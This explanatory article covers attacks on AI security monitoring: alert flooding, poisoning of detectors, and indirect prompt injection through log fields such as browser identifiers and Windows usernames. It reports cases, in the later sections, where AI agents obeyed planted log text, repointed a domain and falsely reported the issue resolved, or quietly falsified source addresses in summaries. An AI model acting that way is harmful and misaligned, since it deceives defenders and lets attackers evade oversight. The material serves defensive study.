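# Attacks that cause false alerts, or hide real ones, in AI security monitoring

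## How automated monitoring turns records into alerts

Security monitoring means collecting the records that computer systems keep about themselves, such as logs, measurements and traces of requests, and searching them for signs of an attack. These records are called telemetry. In larger organisations, this is the job of a security operations centre (SOC), a team, with its tools, that watches the organisation's systems and investigates alerts. People can read only a small fraction of the telemetry, so software reads it first. In recent years, some of that software has been built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

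A monitor is the whole system that collects records, checks them for signs of danger and raises alerts. The triage model is the AI model inside it that labels, ranks, summarises or closes alerts. Much of the triage model's input comes from outsiders, including attackers. For example, someone who probes a web server in effect writes part of the evidence about the probing. An attacker can therefore try to make the monitor raise a false alert or keep it from raising a real one.

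### One web request, step by step

Suppose someone trying to break into a company's website guesses folder names, hoping to find an administrator's page or a forgotten backup. Each guess is an ordinary web request. If the folder doesn't exist, the server returns an error and records the time, the visitor's network address, the requested path, the error code and the browser's name in its log. The visitor supplies the path and the browser name, and the server copies both into the log unchanged.

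The line then goes to a central store, a security information and event management system (SIEM), where a detector compares it with a set of rules. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, used a SIEM called Wazuh to test AI triage on recorded traffic. One of Wazuh's rules fires when a web server returns this kind of error, and another fires when the same source causes several. Each match produces an alert before anyone has judged whether the activity is an attack. A broken link on a harmless page can trigger the same kind of rule.

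The next step is triage. In that test, the model received a single alert and a few search tools, which let it look up related alerts, follow an address or user name through other records, or count how often something had happened. It then had to escalate the alert to an analyst or dismiss it, and give a reason. Other triage models write a summary or assign a priority instead. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that outputs a risk label, from low to critical, in a format that response software can read directly.

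In the last step, a person or a program acts on the alert. An analyst may investigate further and call in colleagues. If a program handles the alert, it may lock an account or block a network address within seconds. A dismissed alert usually leads to no further action, and people may never look at it again.

A wrong dismissal is therefore the more dangerous mistake, and Tsegai and colleagues found that it was also the common one. They tested five ways of organising GPT-4.1's investigation of 1,247 alerts, 225 of which belonged to an attack. GPT-4.1 was released in April 2025 and was well behind the models that security operations centres could buy by late 2026. Even the best approach dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The model repeatedly searched for surrounding activity, found no records, and treated the empty result as a reason to close the alert. Across the five approaches, about a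 third of the missed attack alerts (211 of 602) came from investigations that had retrieved no records. When every search came back empty, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts.

A redesigned agent, in which a second model challenges each proposed decision and a third rules on it, cut the share of missed attack alerts to 3.1%, but it sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, against 8.5% to 14.0% for the others. Both results should be read with caution because two web-error rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A single instruction to escalate every web error would therefore have scored very well. The test is better evidence of how these agents fail than of how often they would fail on a busy public site. The attack consisted of scanning and a little privilege escalation, with no text aimed at the triage model, so the misses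 happened without anyone trying to cause them.

### Why SOCs turned to language models, and what for

Security teams automate alert screening mainly because of volume. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite practitioners' reports of large companies whose SIEMs take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day. Only a tiny fraction become alerts, but Zhao and colleagues still put the number at thousands per team per day, with one to five minutes for each. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), sponsored by the company TandemTrace, estimates that an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts, working without breaks, to give each alert ten minutes (750 hours in total, in eight-hour shifts). SOCs managed before language models, but partly by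 ignoring some alerts. According to Ndichu and colleagues, overloaded analysts skim by severity and write blanket rules that silence noisy detectors, and both habits leave blind spots.

Older automation helps, but it follows a fixed procedure. A language model can read an unfamiliar command line or email, explain it in plain words and decide what to look up next.

Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, surveyed 444 practitioners and found that 79% used AI or machine-learning tools, including older techniques, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners between January 2025 and April 2026. Almost all of them found language models useful for digesting threat intelligence, the ongoing reports about new attacks, and several were using or testing them to write incident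 reports. Most did not want the models making core decisions about detection. One said, "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms." Another described a model that kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft, because a large encrypted transfer in the middle of the night looks much the same in both cases.

But in the same interviews, the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees described an application already used for "impossible traveller" alerts, which fire when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, found a similar range in 892 Reddit posts from December 2022 to September 2025. Practitioners mostly described the models as an aid to their own decisions, less often as part of a triage pipeline supervised by a human, and rarely as fully autonomous.

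Ordinary companies can let software close security alerts unsupervised, though manuals and sales figures don't show how many do. Microsoft sells a triage agent that starts when a relevant alert appears. If the agent judges the alert harmless, it marks it as a false positive and resolves it; otherwise, it leaves the incident open for an analyst. The feature is generally available for emails that users report as phishing and in preview for cloud and identity alerts. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes a similar agent that waits five minutes by default for late-arriving events, then investigates for about a minute on average. It stops early if the alert looks low-risk. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* reports Google's figure of more than 5 million alerts investigated so far.

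Language models may not always be the best tool for classifying alerts. Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*, gave 178 hand-labelled alerts to eight general-purpose models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Ai2. Several caught most of the real threats, but all of them struggled to rank alerts by urgency. A simple statistical classifier, of a kind much older than language models, had the best overall score at telling true alerts from false ones. The sample is small, and the classifier had the advantage of being trained on labelled examples.

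### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Four terms describe how well a monitor works. A false alarm is an alert about something that did not happen or is harmless. A missed attack is a real attack that produced no alert, or whose alert someone wrongly closed. The base rate is the share of all records that are malicious, and precision is the share of alerts that are about real attacks.

The base rate, or the share of records that are malicious, is usually very small, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a monitor reads 1,000,000 records a day, 10 of them malicious, and its detector flags 99% of the malicious records and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will produce about 10 true alerts and 1,000 false ones each day.

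| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |

The day ends with about 10 true alerts and 1,000 false ones. Precision is 9.9 divided by 1,009.9, or about 1%. Written generally, with *b* for the base rate, *d* for the share of malicious records the detector flags and *f* for the share of harmless records it flags:

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

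Because *b* is so small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Even with a perfect detection rate, precision would still be about 1%. Cutting *f* to a tenth of its value raises precision to 9%, and *f* has to fall to about 1 in 100,000 before half of the alerts are true.

Stefan Axelsson made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, which he presented in 1999 and published in a fuller version in 2000. He imagined a small installation with a million audit records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion touching ten records. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 2% of alarms would be real. With a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, two-thirds would be. The fallacy's name comes from statistics, where the usual example is a medical test. If a test is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease, about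 99 of every 100 people it flags don't have it.

Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested to Axelsson that most people would lose faith in an alarm long before half its alerts were false. He was reasoning by analogy, since nobody had run such experiments in computer security at the time, but alert fatigue has since become one of the best-known complaints in the profession, and attackers exploit it. He also doubted that the base rate would improve, because faster computers produce more records while the number of intrusions may not grow as fast. A later measurement cited by Ndichu and colleagues supports him. At one large SOC, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. Because the detector had already filtered the records to produce these alerts, the figure measures precision, which was a hundred times worse than in the worked example.

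A triage model acts as a second filter. Suppose it keeps 97% of true alerts and clears 99% of false ones, roughly the rates of Tsegai and colleagues' redesigned agent on their benchmark. From the 1,010 alerts in the example, it would pass on about 10 true and 10 false, few enough for an analyst to read in a morning. This improvement explains much of the appeal of triage models, but it depends on how many of the incoming alerts are real. In that benchmark, 18% of the alerts belonged to an attack. If only one alert in 10,000 were real, about 1% of the alerts the same filter passed on would be real.

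When nearly all alerts are harmless, a model that closes them too readily is still right almost every time, and the rare attack it closes by mistake barely lowers its overall accuracy.

### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection

Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection are two ways to interfere with a triage model, and people often confuse them. A jailbreak is an input crafted to make a model break its rules. Usually a person types it directly to the model, such as a chatbot user who wants instructions that the chatbot should refuse to give. In indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in data that a model will later read, without interacting with the model directly. For example, the folder-guesser above could set the browser name to a sentence addressed to any AI that might later read the log. The triage model receives its operator's instructions and the log line together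 as text, and nothing in the wording reliably shows which parts the model should obey.

Most attacks on security monitoring that involve hostile text are of this indirect kind, although both kinds are called jailbreaks. Screening what a SOC's own staff type to a model does not stop these attacks, because the hostile text arrives through the telemetry. The SOC also has no user account to ban. The attacker usually never sees the model's answer and has to guess whether the trick worked. The two routes overlap when a monitor watches a chatbot, because the same message is a prompt for the chatbot and a record for the monitor.

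Practitioners are aware of the problem. Thurner and colleagues left prompt injection off the list of risks they showed interviewees, but the interviewees kept bringing it up.

### What an attacker wants from a monitor

Attacks on a monitor have four possible aims: a false alarm, suppression, no verdict, or a harmful response.

A false alarm takes up the defender's time, which an attacker can use to act elsewhere in the network. It can also lead investigators to suspect an innocent party. If false alarms happen often enough, staff stop trusting the monitor. Burglars have long understood this effect, and Axelsson cites advice from 1948 to tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. When a monitor watches for people in crisis, a false alarm can lead to unwanted intervention in the life of someone who is in no danger.

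Suppression means getting the monitoring system to label a real attack harmless, play it down or leave it out of a summary. This gives the attacker time to work unnoticed, which is often the most valuable thing for an intruder. Suppression leaves little trace, because a closed alert looks like thousands of other closed alerts. The attacker also doesn't always have to overturn a sound judgement. The agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested were already dismissing most attack alerts when their searches found nothing, so making dismissal slightly more likely may be enough.

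Some attackers only need to stop the model from reaching a verdict on an alert, by making it refuse, time out, break off or return output that the next program cannot parse. If the defender has set the monitor to fail open, it lets the unchecked item through and the attack succeeds. If the monitor is set to fail closed, it holds the item back, and an attacker who causes enough failures can halt legitimate work. Alerts can also go without a verdict when there is no attack. Google's agent, for example, times out after 20 minutes at most, keeps no queue, and does not automatically analyse alerts beyond its usage limit.

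In a harmful response, the attacker gets the defender's own monitoring program to lock an executive's account, block a business partner's address or shut down a working server, without needing the access to do any of this directly. The attack often starts with a false alarm, but the damage comes from the actions the monitor has permission to take. One analyst interviewed by Thurner and colleagues argued for automatic action because a wrongly locked account does little harm, since an administrator can unlock it the next day. That argument is reasonable for honest mistakes, but much weaker when an attacker chooses which accounts to lock, how many and when.

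## Flooding a monitor with events that look like attacks

An attacker who knows a detector's criteria can cause false alarms without deceiving any AI model, by producing records that meet those criteria. The detector still works as designed. The folder-guesser in the earlier example sets off the web-error rules by accident, but someone who wanted to trigger them could request thousands of missing pages. Alert flooding means producing many events that match a detector's criteria in order to exhaust the system or the people who review its alerts.

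Detectors' criteria are often public. Many detectors compare network traffic with signatures, which are short descriptions of known attacks. A signature might describe a packet (a small unit of network data) sent to a certain port and containing a certain run of bytes. Anyone can download the signatures of Snort, a free and widely used detector, and attackers were doing so by 2001.

### Stick

In March 2001 the FBI warned the public about Stick, a program that Coretez Giovanni had written but not yet released. Tedesco and Aickelin, in *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*, recall a "media furore" over the claim that Stick could disarm intrusion detectors. Stick read Snort's detection rules and produced packets to match them. Giovanni explained in *Fun with Packets* that the rules are in effect a small programming language, so Giovanni wrote a compiler that turned them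 into a packet generator. Defenders could easily have filtered out a fixed set of fake attacks, but a generator built from the current rules was harder to filter and could take in new rules without being rewritten.

Stick set off more than 450 alarms within two seconds, a rate that would produce 60,000 in less than five minutes. The sensor's processor reached 100% and was too overloaded to respond to the keyboard command that should have stopped it, while the database filled with alarms from random addresses, some of them impossible. Giovanni asked how anyone would find the one real attack among 60,000 alarms, and described Stick as an attack on the people behind the detector, not on the network. Organisations hire just enough analysts for a normal load, so a flood produces more alarms than they can handle.

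Tedesco and Aickelin list three ways a flood does damage. It can fill the sensor's storage, so that the sensor stops logging. It can trigger alerts faster than the sensor can send them, so that the sensor loses some or stops working. It can also leave the analyst unable to tell real attacks from false ones. Better hardware helps with the first two problems, but Tedesco and Aickelin doubted that hiring would solve the third, because extra people on a complex analytical task need so much coordination that they can even slow it down.

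Giovanni also described a trick that needs only a handful of decoys. A scan for one particular backdoor program tries the same port on many machines, and a detector can recognise that pattern. If the attacker mixes in a few random ports, the detector may label the scan an ordinary port scan. The response team trusts the label and may never look at the packets.

### Squealing and its five uses

A group at Illinois State University had been working on the same weakness since autumn 2000. Patton, Yurcik and Doss, in *An Achilles’ Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, called the technique "squealing", after the pig in Snort's logo. Their tool, which they kept to themselves, could imitate almost every signature in the rule files of Snort 1.6.3, several hundred in all, either one at a time or all at once. They thought Stick was crude by comparison, since a competent administrator would recognise such a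 flood immediately. A few well-chosen false alarms would be much harder to notice, and they described five things an attacker could do with them:

- **Masking:** hide a real attack among false ones that have varied sources and signatures.
- **Misdirection:** forge the source address, so that one organisation seems to be attacking another.
- **Discrediting evidence:** plant enough false alarms to cast doubt on everything the detector has recorded.
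- **Conditioning:** repeat a suspicious-looking activity until the administrator marks it as a false positive, then use the same activity to break in.
- **Statistical poisoning:** feed misleading data to a detector that learns what normal traffic looks like, especially while it is still in training.

Patton and colleagues showed that they could set off Snort's alarms at will. They did not try any of these five uses against a working security team, and they tested no other detector. They thought it highly likely that other products had the same weakness, including detectors that look for unusual behaviour instead of known signatures, but said that those would need their own experiment.

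### Checking that a connection exists

Both tools took advantage of a shortcut in the detectors. Most internet traffic uses TCP, a protocol in which two machines exchange three short messages, called a handshake, before either sends any data. A real attack over TCP has to complete the handshake first. But to save time, Snort and most commercial detectors checked each packet separately. A lone packet with the right bytes set off the alarm, even though it belonged to no connection and could do no harm.

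Patton and colleagues proposed that detectors keep track of connections and check whether a suspicious packet belongs to one. They also wanted detectors to check which way the packet is travelling. Some signatures describe a reply from an infected machine inside the network, and a genuine reply passes a sensor on the inside before it reaches one on the outside, while a forged reply arrives from outside. They also suggested varying the matching method at random, so that an attacker who knew the rules could no longer be sure of triggering an alarm. They admitted that this would not work for every signature and that attackers would adapt.

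Snort's developers added connection tracking in version 1.8. Before that, an attacker could trigger alerts without opening a connection, which Tedesco and Aickelin compare to picking up a telephone and talking without dialling. Afterwards, an attacker had to send at least three packets per alert and find a machine on the monitored network that would answer. Forging random source addresses also became much harder, because the attacker had to receive the machine's reply to complete the handshake.

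The fix has limits because some attacks fit into a single packet and some protocols have no handshake to check. It also doesn't help against an attacker who makes a real connection. A failed login or a request for a missing page is then a genuine event, and much of what a modern SOC monitors is events like these. Rate limits and grouping can shrink a flood (Tedesco and Aickelin cut one from 300,299 alerts to 109), but a limit that drops alerts can also drop the alert for a real attack.

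### Allergy attacks

In the early 2000s, worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) spread too fast for people to write signatures against them, so researchers built systems that wrote the signatures automatically. Such a system collects suspicious traffic, looks for byte sequences that recur in it, and has the network's outer defences block anything that contains them. An attacker who supplies the suspicious traffic can therefore influence what the defences block.

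*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) describes the allergy attack, in which an attacker gets an automatic signature generator to write signatures that match legitimate traffic, so that the organisation blocks its own customers or staff.

Researchers tried one such attack on Autograph, a system that works in two stages. Autograph first looks for scanners, which are outside addresses that make many failed attempts to connect. It then collects whatever those addresses send over successful connections, cuts it into blocks and turns the most common blocks into signatures. In the attack, two machines made enough failed connection attempts for Autograph to list them as scanners. They then sent pieces of an ordinary web request, the kind that a browser sends to open a page on the victim's site.

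Chung and Mok made the test harder by giving Autograph a list of forbidden signatures that already covered the target requests. They got around the list by sending random fragments of the requests. Autograph split the fragments into blocks at different places than it split the complete request, so some of the blocks were not on the list. In each round, every machine sent 30 fragments and made 50 connections per fragment. At least 8 of every 10 rounds produced a signature for all three target pages, at every setting where the fragments were long enough to make a block. Many of the signatures would have blocked every web request from Internet Explorer, then the dominant browser.

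Chung and Mok ran this test offline. They played recordings of the attack traffic to Autograph, without the background traffic of a real network, and counted signatures instead of blocked visitors. They also examined the algorithms of eight other systems but did not run attacks on them. Most looked vulnerable from this analysis because they treated traffic as strings of bytes and did not check which bytes made an attack work. The exception was Vigilante, which replays an attack in isolation and identifies which features of the input let it take over the program. An ordinary web request can't produce a signature in Vigilante because it doesn't take over the program.

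Defenders can compare each new signature with a sample of normal traffic before using it, but an attacker can get around this check by targeting traffic that doesn't exist yet. News sites, for example, often put the date in their web addresses, so a signature containing next week's date would match nothing in today's sample but would block next week's stories. In a follow-up paper, Chung and Mok described two more advanced attacks that this kind of check cannot stop when normal traffic has certain common characteristics.

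### Teaching a monitor to ignore an attack

Unlike allergy attacks, which make a monitor block too much, conditioning and statistical poisoning make it miss real attacks. Giovanni gave an early example from a detector built at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which scored events by how unusual they were. Its operators learned not to trust the scores once an intrusion had begun, because a long enough attack started to count as normal. Giovanni suspected that fake attacks would have the same effect, but reported no test of this.

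Later researchers did test statistical poisoning. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) examines a detector that keeps a running average of normal traffic and flags anything too far from it. An attacker can repeatedly send data that falls just inside the boundary to drag the average towards an attack planned for later. The paper proves that the average can move only so far, depending on the attacker's share of the traffic and the highest false alarm rate the defender will tolerate. An outsider who supplies only a little of the detector's training data may therefore never move the average far enough to hide the planned attack.

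Conditioning affects people's judgements, and many monitors now learn from those judgements. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) describes AACT, a system that learns to copy analysts' past decisions and automatically dismisses alerts that look clearly harmless. *Adversarial vs behavioural-based defensive AI with joint, continual and active learning* (2020) describes a French design that puts each alert an analyst marks as false into a database used for filtering. When similar alerts accumulate there, they become training data. Hand-written exceptions can have a similar effect, and according to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), they accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules.

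An attacker who already controls one machine could exploit this feedback by repeating an activity that has an innocent explanation but is also a step in the planned attack, such as a large encrypted transfer at night. For several weeks, the attacker would send only worthless data. Analysts would investigate, find that nothing of value had left the network and close the alerts. A triage model that trains on those closures, or looks up similar past cases before deciding, would come to treat the transfers as harmless, and the attacker could then send out the customer database in the same way.

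Careful labelling might not prevent this, because the analysts' closures could all be reasonable. Older work on worm signatures gives this worry some support. In *Paragraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) attacked a signature generator called Polygraph with samples that were all correctly labelled as malicious. They chose the samples' contents so that Polygraph would learn the wrong features, which was enough to prevent or badly delay an accurate result.

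An outsider might be able to condition a triage model built on a language model by sending decoys and waiting for analysts to close them, but this is still an inference. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) describes the closest experiment, in which researchers deliberately trained a triage model to dismiss, or heavily play down, any alert containing a certain string. In their scenario, a security team adopts the model because it beats the old one on a security benchmark. So a triage model can have a serious blind spot and still do well in tests. But the researchers controlled the training directly. An attacker who can only send decoys has much less control, and how many closed decoys the attack would need is unknown.

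### Attacks on attention

Masking only requires analysts to run out of time or concentration, so it works even if the monitor learns nothing from the decoys. Analysts already run out of both without decoys. *CORTEX* (2025) cites the breach of the American retailer Target, where security products raised alerts that were lost in the noise.

Huang and Zhu (2021), in *RADAMS*, call deliberate flooding an informational denial-of-service attack, in which the attacker launches many feints to use up the operators' attention and hides real attacks among them. In one of their examples, an attacker repeatedly enters wrong passwords on a database while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. The login alerts keep the operators too busy to respond to the temperature sensors in time.

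Their model follows one operator in the control room of an industrial plant. Each alert takes time to inspect, and new ones arrive in the meantime. The operator may drop an unfinished inspection to look at a newer alert. As alerts pile up, the operator's stress rises, and beyond a certain point the operator works less efficiently. This part of the model comes from the Yerkes–Dodson law, a finding in psychology that performance improves with moderate stress and declines when stress becomes too high.

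Part of the model is simple enough to work by hand. Suppose the operator turns to every new alert as soon as it arrives. Let *β* be the average number of alerts arriving per second, at random moments, and *d* the number of seconds needed for one inspection. The chance of finishing an inspection before the next alert interrupts it is

*P* = e^(−*βd*)

Only the product *βd* matters, so an attacker can do equal damage by sending twice as many decoys or by making each one take twice as long to check. Huang and Zhu's remedy, also called RADAMS, is to make the next few alerts less noticeable while the operator finishes the current one. If it hides the next *m* alerts completely, the chance of finishing becomes

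*P* = e^(−*βd*) × (1 + *βd* + (*βd*)²/2! + … + (*βd*)^*m*/*m*!)

If three new alerts arrive, on average, in the time one inspection needs, an operator who is shown every alert finishes about 5% of inspections. Hiding the three alerts that follow each opened one raises this to about 65%. The operator then opens only one alert in four, but still finishes 0.65 inspections for every four alerts instead of 0.2. The hidden alerts may include the real attack. When alerts arrive slowly, hiding them does more harm than good.

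In the main experiment, Huang and Zhu simulated 24-hour shifts in which a new attack or feint arrived every 6 to 15 seconds on average. Real attacks took 15 to 20 seconds to inspect, and each unfinished or ignored alert cost $300. RADAMS learned by trial and error to play down three alerts, the maximum allowed. This reduced the expected long-run cost by 16% to 20%. For high-priority alerts from physical equipment, for example, the cost fell from $1,527 to $1,221.

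No human operators took part, and the inspection times and dollar values were assumptions based on earlier work, so the results are weak evidence of how much a real team would gain. The simulation is more useful for showing when RADAMS fails. It gave no benefit when feints cost the attacker a tenth as much as real attacks and made up more than 80% of the attacker's events. When feints cost half as much as real attacks, an attacker with a fixed budget did the most damage by sending about equal numbers of both.

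### A queue with room for 200

Most alerts in a SOC wait in a queue, and a simple calculation shows what a flood does to it. Suppose a team can investigate 200 alerts a day and normally receives 150, of which 5 are real. It investigates all of them and finds all 5 attacks. Then an attacker adds 1,000 decoys that look exactly like the other alerts. The queue now holds 1,150, and if the team picks 200 at random, the expected number of real cases among them is

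5 × 200 / 1,150 ≈ 0.9

On about 38% of such days, the team would investigate none of the five.

Teams usually start with the alerts that look most serious, which is sensible but can be exploited. If the decoys look more urgent than the real attack, a team that works strictly from the top may never reach the real one. In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) make the related point that if a team ranks alerts in a fixed way, a determined attacker can choose attacks that the team rarely investigates. They propose a partly random policy, calculated on the assumption that the attacker knows the policy but not which alerts the team will choose next.

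Now suppose a triage model removes 90% of the decoys and nothing else. The queue shrinks to 250, the team investigates 80% of it, and the expected number of real cases investigated rises to 4. This large improvement depends on the model recognising decoys without also closing alerts about real attacks.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Its triage models closed about 90% of false alerts, cutting them from 32.7 a day to about 3. But they also closed so many genuine alerts that 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks the earlier stage had detected (31% to 44%) no longer appeared in the analysts' queue. Rerunning the triage stage didn't catch these mistakes, because the verdicts on all 169 alerts stayed the same. A stricter rule let the model close an alert only when its confidence was high and its risk score was not. For flash-lite, the model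 that lost 17 attacks, this recovered 6 of them but added 4.6 false alerts a day.

The table applies these rates to the queue. The last row covers the worst case, in which the decoys resemble the real attacks so closely that the model can't tell them apart and closes 90% of both.

| Situation | Alerts left in the queue | Share investigated | Real cases investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 150 | 100% | 5 |
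| 1,000 decoys, no triage model | 1,150 | 17% | 0.9 |
| Model closes 90% of decoys and nothing else | 250 | 80% | 4 |
| Model closes 90% of all harmless alerts and 31–44% of real cases | about 118 | 100% | 2.8–3.5 |
| Model closes 90% of decoys and 90% of real cases | about 246 | 81% | 0.4 |

With the measured error rates, the model still helps during a flood, because the team investigates about three real cases instead of one. In the worst case, using the model is worse than having none. The filter works only if the decoys look real in the queue but turn out to be fake on closer inspection, perhaps because nothing happened after the supposed break-in. An attacker can make that inspection harder by adding a few convincing follow-up events to each decoy, or by using real but unimportant attacks as decoys.

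The attacker can also send more decoys. If there are 10,000, a model that removes 90% of them leaves 1,000, and the team is back to investigating 0.9 real cases a day. The attacker has to send ten times as many decoys to get past the model, but this is little extra work if each decoy is a single web request.

The measured error rates also apply on days without a flood. A team that can investigate all 150 alerts would miss 1.5 to 2.2 of its 5 real cases a day if it let the same model close alerts first.

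## How an attacker's text reaches the model that reads alerts

A flood depends on the number of events and hardly at all on their wording. A language model also reads the wording, so an attacker can try to influence it with a few sentences in a single record. This works only if the sentences get from the log into the model's input and the model acts on them.

### The fields that outsiders write

Most log entries mix facts that the defender's system observed with text that someone else supplied, such as the path and browser name in the folder-guesser's requests. The browser name is part of the browser identifier (the User-Agent header), where the sender can put a false name or a whole paragraph.

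| Record | Text an outsider can choose | Facts the system adds |
|---|---|---|
| Web request | Web address, browser identifier, form contents | Time, visitor's network address, response code |
| Failed login | Attempted username | Time, reason for the failure |
| Domain query (looking up a site's network address) | The name being looked up | Time, machine that asked |
| Email | Subject and other headers, attachment's file name | Time of arrival, server that delivered it |
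| Cloud file storage | Name of the requested file, browser identifier | Time, account, action, error code |

The attacker in *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) only needs to send traffic to a public service. This attacker has no account, no foothold in the internal network and no way to change a log after the defender has collected it. A monitor routinely collects text from attackers, whereas in most indirect prompt injection the attacker has to plant text in a document or web page and hope that someone's AI model retrieves it. One request to the service can carry both the attack and the sentence meant to hide it.

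Cloud providers' logs have the same weakness. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, built an AI agent that investigates visits to a decoy storage folder with a tempting name, which no employee has a reason to open. They use nine log fields, of which the provider determines seven and the visitor supplies two, the file name and the browser identifier. The agent groups events by provider-supplied fields alone, so a visitor can't control the grouping by choosing what to write. But the visitor's two fields still reach the model, and the prototype lacks the safeguards that Manivannan and Alharthi consider necessary before real use. They also point out that decoys make the problem worse, because an intruder who suspects a decoy knows that a defender will examine whatever happens there, and can choose file names accordingly.

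### Why a blocked request still leaves its text behind

A firewall that blocks a request still records the attempt so that analysts can see what someone tried. A failed login likewise leaves an entry containing the attempted username. These failures may be more likely to reach a triage model than a successful intrusion that resembles normal use, because many detection rules look for failures.

At the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, the company Tenet demonstrated an attack that reaches an AI agent through a firewall's log. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, a firewall run by Cloudflare, which handles about a fifth of web traffic, blocked a malicious request and logged it word for word. The request's browser identifier contained instructions, which SC Media says Tenet had disguised as output from a security scanner. When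 an analyst asked an AI agent to review the event, the agent followed the instructions, pointed the organisation's web domain at the attacker and reported the issue as resolved. Tenet says the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Tenet sells protection against rogue agents and chose the set-up itself, so its nine-out-of-ten result doesn't indicate how often the attack would work elsewhere. The demonstration does show that a firewall can work correctly and still deliver the attacker's text to a model.

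### From the log to the model's input

Suppose an attacker guessing folder names has hidden a sentence for the triage model in the browser identifier, and the log line has reached the SIEM. *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026) lists the next steps. The SIEM parses the line, splitting it into named fields, and then normalises it by fitting those fields to a standard format. After that, it applies its rules and stores the events for later searches.

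Parsing is unlikely to remove the sentence. A parser separates the fixed words of a log message, which the software's developers wrote, from the details that change with each event. The attacker's text is one of those details, so a good parser will extract all of it and store it in the "browser identifier" field. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes some parsers that use language models, so a model may read the attacker's text well before triage begins.

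If the triage model reads only alerts, the attacker's event also has to trigger a rule. Wazuh, the SIEM in the earlier triage test, sends an event to the alert store only if it matches a rule with a severity above zero. Intruders usually try to avoid triggering rules, but this attacker can do it deliberately by requesting a missing page. The attacker's sentence can then stay in storage until an analyst or an automatic job asks the model about it.

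The text may still not reach the model intact, because the SIEM may drop a field it doesn't recognise, alter some characters or cut off the end of a long value. Pandey and Bhujang, whose synthetic logs included none of these changes, note that they could help an attacker as well as hinder one. Cutting a web address short, for example, might remove its suspicious end and leave an instruction near the start. PointGuard AI reports that OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, copied browser identifiers into its own log at full length, even from visitors who had not logged in. Where software does limit length, an attacker can try splitting the text across several log entries.

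Finally, software assembles the model's input. The simplest triage systems paste in the whole alert. The system in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) sends a structured description of the incident, its severity and a redacted excerpt from the original log. This kind of redaction is meant to remove personal data and network details, so it can leave an attacker's instruction in place if the instruction is written in ordinary words. Koutidis and colleagues treat the excerpt as hostile and use a separate filter to look for instructions in it.

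Other systems let an analyst ask a question about a large store of logs. Because the logs don't all fit into the model's input, a search program first picks the entries that seem most relevant to the question and passes them to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker's text can influence the answer only if the search picks the entry that contains it. The attacker can make that more likely by filling the entry with words that an analyst is likely to ask about, such as "failed authentication".

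An attacker's text can also reach the model by chance. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) describes Sieve, a tool that shows a model a few sample lines from a log so that it can work out the format and write a program to search the log. If the sample includes a line from an attacker, the model reads it, even though it hasn't been asked to judge the lines.

### A Windows username with room for instructions

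LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, first published in September 2025, shows what can happen when an attacker's text reaches the model intact. Tom Neaves, a consultant in the company's SpiderLabs team, hid instructions in the browser identifier of one web request, the address of another and the username of a failed remote login. In each case, a model asked to summarise the log replaced the true source address with a false one and didn't mention the change.

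Neaves then tried Windows, which writes an event numbered 4625 whenever a login fails. Microsoft's documentation gave a limit of 20 characters for the username, too short for most instructions, but when Neaves entered 30, all of them appeared in the event. In a longer test, the event included 120 characters in the username and another 120 in the domain field.

With that much space, Neaves wrote two instructions telling the model to name a payroll computer as the source of the failed login and not to mention the change. The model's summary named the payroll computer, gave a false network address for it, and advised the analyst to investigate that address. In the scenario, the analyst would examine a machine that wasn't involved while the attack continued elsewhere.

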